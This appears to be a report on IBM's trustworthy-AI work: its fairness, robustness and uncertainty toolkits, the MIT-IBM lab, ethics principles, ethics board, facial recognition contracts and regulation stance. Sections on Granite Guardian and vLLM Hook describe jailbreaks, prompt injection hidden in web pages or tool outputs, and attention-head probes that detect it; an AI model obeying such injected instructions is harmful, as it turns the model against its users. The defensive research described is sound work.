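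Soumya Ghosh provides a firmer link between UQ360 and MIT. The toolkit's infinitesimal jackknife comes from *Approximate Cross-Validation for Structured Models* (2020), which Ghosh wrote with Tamara Broderick of MIT and three others. One way to find out how much a model depends on its particular training data is to change the data slightly, train again and see how the predictions move. Doing this hundreds of times is expensive for a large model. The infinitesimal jackknife trains the model once and calculates approximately what the other runs would have produced:

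new setting ≈ trained setting + sum over records of (change in record's weight × sensitivity to that record)

A "setting" here is one of the numbers the model learned. The sensitivity is how quickly that number would change if a record counted slightly more in training.

An average is a simple model that shows how this works. Suppose five houses sold for $200,000, $250,000, $300,000, $350,000 and $900,000, so the average is $400,000. The last house is $500,000 above the average, so the average's sensitivity to that house's weight is $500,000 / 5 = $100,000. Removing the house changes its weight by −1, so the method estimates a new average of $400,000 − $100,000 = $300,000. The true figure is $275,000. The estimate is poor here because one house is a fifth of the data, and it is much better when each record is a small part of the data. UQ360 applies the same idea to a model's learned settings,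 and the spread in the resulting predictions indicates how uncertain they are.

The paper with Broderick came from a collaboration between IBM and MIT and produced a method in the toolkit. Shared authorship alone doesn't show that the lab funded the work. Ghosh also added to the toolkit a method developed with different co-authors, a type of Bayesian neural network designed to ignore unnecessary connections.

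AIF360 has an optional add-on called inFairness, which deals with individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly. The group metrics in AIF360 can miss violations of this principle. A bank could approve 48% of men and 48% of women and still reject a woman whose finances are identical to those of a man it approves. To check for such cases, someone first has to define which differences between people are relevant, which is often the hardest part.

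Programmers can install inFairness together with AIF360 through a single command, and the same list of options includes ART. This is a link in the code, but AIF360's instructions don't credit the lab with creating or funding inFairness, so they aren't evidence of a transfer from the lab.

### Granite Guardian and vLLM Hook

Several of the toolkits' authors have moved on to language-model safety. Sattigeri describes himself as the lead researcher for *Granite Guardian*, IBM's family of models that check prompts and responses and also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. The ACL Anthology's *Prasanna Sattigeri* page lists 22 authors for the 2025 paper on the models, including Michael Hind and Kush Varshney, who worked on AIF360 and AIX360, and Ambrish Rawat, who worked on ART.

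At least one other author, Manish Nagireddy, also belongs to both organizations, according to the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Manish Nagireddy* page, which gives his current focus as detecting unsafe inputs and outputs. But IBM releases the models under its own Granite brand, and neither man's double affiliation shows that the lab funded their development. Sattigeri was still working on the models in spring 2026, when Hugging Face's *Prasanna Sattigeri* page recorded his updates to Granite Guardian's adapters, small add-ons that give a language model a specialized skill, and to a separate set of adapters for uncertainty.

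Research at the lab may also be useful to Granite Guardian. MIT's *Charting the future of AI, from safer answers to faster thinking* describes an MIT-IBM team's work on probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal state to predict, for example, whether a prompt is safe. The team looked for ways to tell when a probe is unreliable, such as when the data is unlike its training examples. The method can also help find examples that people mislabeled. MIT names Granite Guardian as an application where better probes would matter, but does not say that IBM has adopted the method.

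Irene Ko's career is the best-documented case of someone moving from the lab to IBM. In *From MIT to IBM, expediting AI and quantum deployment* (Hinkel, 2026), Ko says the lab funded her PhD, so she worked with IBM's researchers on trustworthy AI "from day 1". Daniel advised her at MIT and she also worked with Chen, so her training grew out of their partnership on CLEVER. She finished her PhD in 2024 and now works at IBM. Hinkel writes for the lab and presents Ko's move as a success, but Ko's account of the funding is specific.

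At IBM, Ko helps maintain vLLM Hook, an add-on for the popular open-source program vLLM. Companies use vLLM to run language models quickly and cheaply for many users. To save time and memory, vLLM restricts access to a model's internal state, which many research methods need to read or change. The add-on, described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), restores this access. In passive mode, it records selected parts of the internal state without affecting the response. In active mode, it changes them, for instance to make the model follow instructions more closely.

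One passive use is to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine which earlier words it draws on as it writes. Attention Tracker, an earlier method by Ko, Chen, Rawat and others, measures how much certain heads focus on the original instructions. If the focus drops, the hidden text may have distracted the model. To use the method with vLLM Hook, a developer first identifies the useful heads and lists them in a configuration file. The example for an 8-billion-parameter IBM Granite model lists 41. The add-on records the activity of these heads during a request, and a separate component turns that activity into a score.

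This approach takes its signal from the model that is already running, so it doesn't need a second model to read the conversation, as Granite Guardian does. It can also be used with AI agents, which act through tools such as search engines or databases. A probe estimates whether the agent's next action will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, and can flag the action before the agent takes it.

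Ko and colleagues report that Version 1, dated November 4, 2026, slows the model down only slightly, but they still advise developers to record as little as possible because heavy monitoring takes time and memory. They present eight uses but don't measure how many attacks the monitors catch or how often the monitors raise false alarms. So for now, the report is better evidence that these methods can run on vLLM than that they protect models well.

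IBM released the software under its own name. Ko and Chen give IBM e-mail addresses, the code is in the company's GitHub account, and the slides by Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, carry the name IBM Research. The acknowledgements don't mention funding from the lab, but they credit David Cox, its IBM director, with the question that led to the project: "Do your techniques work on vLLM?" Kenney Ng, who leads the lab's AI area for IBM, presented the software with Ko and Chen at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, according to the program for Ko, Chen and Ng's *vLLM-Hook*. The lab had also paid for Ko's doctoral research, and its leaders encouraged the later work that resulted in the software.

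## What do IBM's AI ethics principles commit it to, and has it acted on them?

IBM published three general principles for AI in 2018 and later a list of qualities that a trustworthy system should have. Its firmest promises protect the business clients whose data it handles. An internal board reviews risky projects, but IBM discloses little about the board's decisions. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, then in 2023 signed a government contract that critics called a reversal. Companies outside IBM have used toolkits such as AIF360 more since 2023, though many users lack the training to use them well.

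### The principles of 2018

In its Principles for Trust and Transparency, IBM says that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence, that data and insights belong to their creators, and that new technology must be transparent and explainable. It lists commitments under each principle, some much firmer than others.

The commitments on data are the most concrete. Under them, clients own their data and the insights IBM's AI draws from it, and IBM uses the data only with their agreement and for purposes described in the contract. If a government wants a business client's data, IBM expects it to ask the client. IBM says it will challenge requests that don't follow local law and orders that forbid it to tell the client. A client can enforce much of this through the contract.

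However, "creator" here mostly means the client. If a bank uses IBM's software to analyze loan applications, the bank owns the data and the insights. The applicants have only the rights that privacy law gives them, which IBM promises to respect.

In an earlier version of its page, IBM also ruled out "backdoors", hidden ways for government agencies to get into its products. The newer version repeats two points about data ownership where this passage used to be, so the omission may be an editing mistake rather than a change of policy.

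The principle about augmenting human intelligence is much looser, and none of the commitments under it limits how many jobs an IBM system may replace. IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI* says that people should remain responsible for decisions even when AI supports them. IBM quotes an IBM vice president for human resources technology applying this to the company's own staff: "humans will continue to make decisions about humans". But most of the commitments concern education and retraining, and one is a political position, IBM's opposition to taxing automation.

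Under the third principle, IBM promises to make clear when and why its products use AI, where the main data came from and how it trained the systems. It also accepts that nobody can fully eliminate bias and says it continually tests for bias. Outsiders could check some of this, but IBM doesn't say how much detail it will give them.

### The pillars and what software can test

By November 2024, IBM was also teaching "five pillars of trust" (IBM, 2024). Each of the four toolkits helps with at least one pillar, but none covers a whole pillar.

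| Pillar | Toolkit | What the toolkit can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | AIF360 | Which differences between groups are justified |
| Explainability | AIX360 | Whether the person affected ever gets the explanation |
| Robustness | ART | Whether the model would survive an attack nobody has tried |
| Privacy | ART, in part | Whether people agreed to the use of their data |
| Transparency | UQ360, in part | Whether a company discloses its data sources |

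No software can test whether a company follows the principles about human work and data ownership. AIF360 can show whether a bank's model approves men and women at similar rates, but not whether the bank used the model to replace its loan officers. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem across the field. Ethics guidelines are broad but give no way to measure trustworthiness, while technical tools can measure only part of it.

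IBM has since reworded both lists. On a newer, undated page, it folds explainability into transparency, leaving four pillars. It also extends fairness to "human value alignment", such as not generating hateful content, and adds human agency, societal wellbeing and environmental sustainability as "impact dimensions". The data principle now covers responsible collection, sharing and use, and no longer mentions ownership. In 2018 IBM promised to augment and "not replace" human intelligence; its goal now is to extend human capability and let people take on more "value-adding" work.

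The new list covers most of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that an EU expert group set out in 2019, which Papademas and colleagues use as their standard. Only accountability, meaning who answers for a system that does harm, lacks its own heading, though IBM names it as an aim of the framework. The company relies on its ethics board to put the principles into practice.

### The AI Ethics Board

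IBM says it formed the AI Ethics Board in 2019, while Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021) dates it to 2018. IBM has since renamed it the Responsible Technology Board and extended its work to other new technologies, such as quantum computing. In 2021 the board consisted of about 20 department leaders. The members IBM named in 2024 were all IBM employees. They included Kush Varshney, one of the toolkits' authors, and executives for product management, sustainability and public policy.

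Most projects never reach the board. Each business unit has "AI Ethics Focal Points", staff who review proposed uses first. They consider what data went into the technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could later use it for harm. They deal with some risks themselves and send other cases to the board, which can set conditions or reject the proposed use. A committee of IBM's most senior leaders oversees the board.

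In one publicly known case, a client asked IBM early in the COVID-19 pandemic to customize facial recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer and then the board's co-chair, told Reuters that the board declined because it had concluded that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, since nobody would keep photographs for an AI database.

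IBM has therefore done more than state its principles, since it turned down a client on grounds that match its privacy pillar. But the account comes from IBM, and outsiders can't tell how typical the case was. In its 2024 report on the board's first five years, IBM doesn't say how many projects the board reviewed, changed or rejected, or whether senior leaders ever overruled it. Google gave Reuters more detail about one of its own cases. Its cloud division's ethics committee voted unanimously against a credit-scoring project, then barred all deals related to creditworthiness until it could resolve its concerns about discrimination.

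Rights activists told Reuters that an internal committee can't be truly independent and that competition limits what it will disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought a transparent, independent committee could be the best solution but considered it unrealistic, and preferred external oversight. The companies replied that they would welcome clear regulation and had a financial interest in acting responsibly. The board's current co-chairs, Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi, compare governance to a car's brakes, which "aren't there to stop us". The comparison reasonably describes a body that mostly attaches conditions, but it also suggests that refusals are meant to be rare.

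### Facial recognition

Facial recognition has tested IBM's principles more publicly than any other product. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research published Gender Shades, a study of commercial software that classified faces by sex. According to Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020), IBM's product had the largest accuracy gap of those tested, scoring 34.4 percentage points lower for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

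One remedy for such a gap is more varied training data. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to help researchers make the technology fairer. It contained measurements of facial features from about a million photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. In March 2019 NBC News reported that people in the photographs had not consented to this use. The photographers had published the pictures under licenses that allowed reuse, but a copyright license doesn't show that the people pictured agreed to have their faces measured.

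IBM replied that it had taken care to comply with privacy principles, that only verified researchers could use the dataset, and that people could opt out. NBC News found opting out difficult, because people had to send links to the photographs they wanted removed and IBM had not published a list of the photographs it had used. IBM had pursued one of its pillars, fairness, at the expense of another, privacy. The principle that data belong to their creators offered little help to the people pictured, since the creator of a photograph is usually the photographer.

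On June 8, 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software", as quoted in Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Krishna also opposed any use of the technology, including other vendors' products, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights. He called for bias testing of AI systems to be audited and reported, according to ChannelE2E's *IBM Abandons Facial Recognition Technology Amid Racial Profiling Concerns*. *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020) reported that IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology.

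The decision cost IBM little directly, because the business had brought in no significant revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2020). It still carried some commercial risk, since the US government is a major IBM customer. IBM later called for US controls on exports of the technology.

Three years later, IBM won a contract with the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration and policing. Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, a joint report with The Verge, put the contract's value at £54.7 million. According to the UK Home Office (2023) notice, the contract runs from June 28, 2023, to June 27, 2028. IBM was to provide a platform for matching biometric data such as fingerprints and faces. Biometric Update lists the platform's uses as immigration control, passports and visas, and police investigations. According to TechSpot, the third of the program's five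 phases included face matching for law enforcement. TechSpot also found that Krishna's letter had disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, more than a year before the contract.

The critics mainly objected to one-to-many matching, in which software identifies a face by comparing it with a whole database. At a passport gate, by contrast, software compares a traveler with one stored photograph. In ERP Today's *IBM changes face with $70m UK Gov recognition software deal*, Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International argued that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law. He wanted IBM to honor its earlier statements by ending such sales, especially to police and immigration authorities. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of stepping over the memory of George Floyd to win the contract.

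IBM said the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, IBM said the platform was not for mass surveillance and helped police and immigration services identify suspects from a database of fingerprints and photographs. IBM added that the platform could not take in video, which a system would normally need to pick faces out of a crowd.

IBM limited what it would sell, but kept more discretion than its announcement suggested. It kept its word if its letter is read literally, because a custom system for one government is not a general-purpose product, and searching a database for a suspect is different from scanning everyone on a street. But the letter led many people to expect more, and the contract is hard to reconcile with the reported end to development. IBM also decides for itself what counts as "general purpose", and its 2024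 report on the ethics board mentions neither the contract nor facial recognition.

### Regulation and open models

Papademas and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, raise the concern that companies can use ethics guidelines to persuade lawmakers that no specific laws are needed. IBM does ask for laws, though fairly narrow ones, an approach it calls "precision regulation". In a policy paper it presented at Davos in January 2020, IBM proposed that companies appoint a lead official for AI ethics and assess each system's potential for harm, and that the law set "different rules for different risks", according to MC Press Online's *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*.

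IBM argues that the danger of AI depends more on how it is used than on the technique. A film recommender and a loan model may use the same algorithm, but only the loan model can deny someone credit. IBM has therefore supported the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act, which places stricter requirements on uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

Montgomery presented this position at a US Senate hearing in May 2023, where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that a government agency license the most capable models. IBM opposes licensing. It wants governments to regulate risks rather than algorithms, hold both the makers and the users of AI systems legally accountable, and support open innovation.

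IBM argues that open models spread the benefits of AI more widely and let more people work on its safety. Its claim that "open is safe" is too strong. Outsiders can examine an open model and find its flaws, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. These risks matter more as models become more capable, so an argument that works for a small model built for business use may not work for the most powerful ones.

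IBM also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It co-founded the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI, with Meta in December 2023, and released a family of its Granite language models as open source in May 2024. Licensing could make open-source models slower and more expensive to release. Risk-based rules, by contrast, create demand for compliance products such as IBM's watsonx.governance. IBM's arguments may still be right, and its support for legal liability could cost it money because it both makes and uses AI systems.

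The company's position has changed little since then. In August 2025 the European Commission listed IBM among the signatories of its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. After renaming the ethics board, IBM repeated its support for precision regulation and called for "interoperability", meaning compatible rules across countries. Its newer list of pillars also includes creating AI in an "open innovation ecosystem". IBM has thus made part of its policy position and business strategy an ethical standard.

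### Do the toolkits change practice?

IBM also counts its open-source toolkits among the ways it puts its principles into practice. Whether they do so outside IBM depends on how people use them. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues observed industry practitioners trying to use such toolkits. The eleven who completed the study had met fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit before.

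Before the interview, each participant built a model to predict which Portuguese secondary school students needed extra tutoring, using about 650 records. In the interview they spent half an hour exploring AIF360 and Fairlearn, a toolkit that Microsoft started, and then used one of them to check and improve their model. They thought aloud as they worked. The researchers also ran an anonymous survey, in which 56 people completed at least one section.

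Nine participants assumed sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such attributes. None of the seven considered whether other columns might carry the same information. Most participants later copied code straight from the tutorials, and only one thought through how the choice of metric or attribute would affect the students.

The toolkits also influenced how people defined the problem. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, such as a grade. Five of them switched to sorting students into categories when they saw that both toolkits supported this better. The switch loses information, because a student just below the cut-off gets the same label as one far below it. One survey respondent had similar trouble applying AIF360 to models that didn't make yes-or-no decisions.

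Participants liked AIF360's well-organized code and its references to research, and several wanted to learn from it rather than apply it directly. But eight noted that Fairlearn's commands resembled those of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, which made Fairlearn easier to fit into their existing work. Some of AIF360's terms, such as "DisparateImpactRemover", were also less intuitive.

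Eleven first-time users in hour-long interviews can't represent the whole industry, and the time limit may have encouraged copying. But participants said they would also copy at work, and 14 of 24 survey respondents agreed they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only 5 of 31 said their organization had a defined process for fairness. Better documentation could explain the metrics but couldn't give people the time or authority to act on them.

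*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) is a much larger review of the evidence, covering 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so the review is independent of IBM but not of the industry. Studies from before 2022 consistently found that few practitioners knew AIF360, Fairlearn and similar toolkits. Since 2023, researchers have found practitioners using them to audit products and adapting them to their own needs. Organizations have also made more use of AIX360. Practitioners said the toolkits made the work easier to start because they no longer had to write everything themselves.

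Use of these toolkits has grown faster than the skill to use them well. More than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the necessary expertise. Many didn't understand the difference between metrics such as disparate impact and equal opportunity. Misusing a toolkit can make an unfair model look acceptable. In one 2023 study, practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit, then picked some to justify calling the model fair. Data scientists in a 2020 study trusted charts from explanation tools without fully understanding them, and rationalized suspicious behavior by the model.

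Over 100 of the 161 studies found the available tools, guidelines and policies too general for particular industries or stages of development, and only 19 proposed something designed for a particular use, industry or stage. Fairness toolkits mostly examine a model's predictions and offer less help with choosing the problem or preparing the data. They also suit chatbots poorly, because harm may come from a made-up answer or an inappropriate tone.

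The review can't show how much the toolkits have made decisions fairer. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so the findings are mainly practitioners' accounts of their own work. A major obstacle, reported in more than 120 studies, was that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners often won more support by pointing to current or coming regulation, which suggests that the laws IBM supports could increase the use of its toolkits more than new algorithms would.
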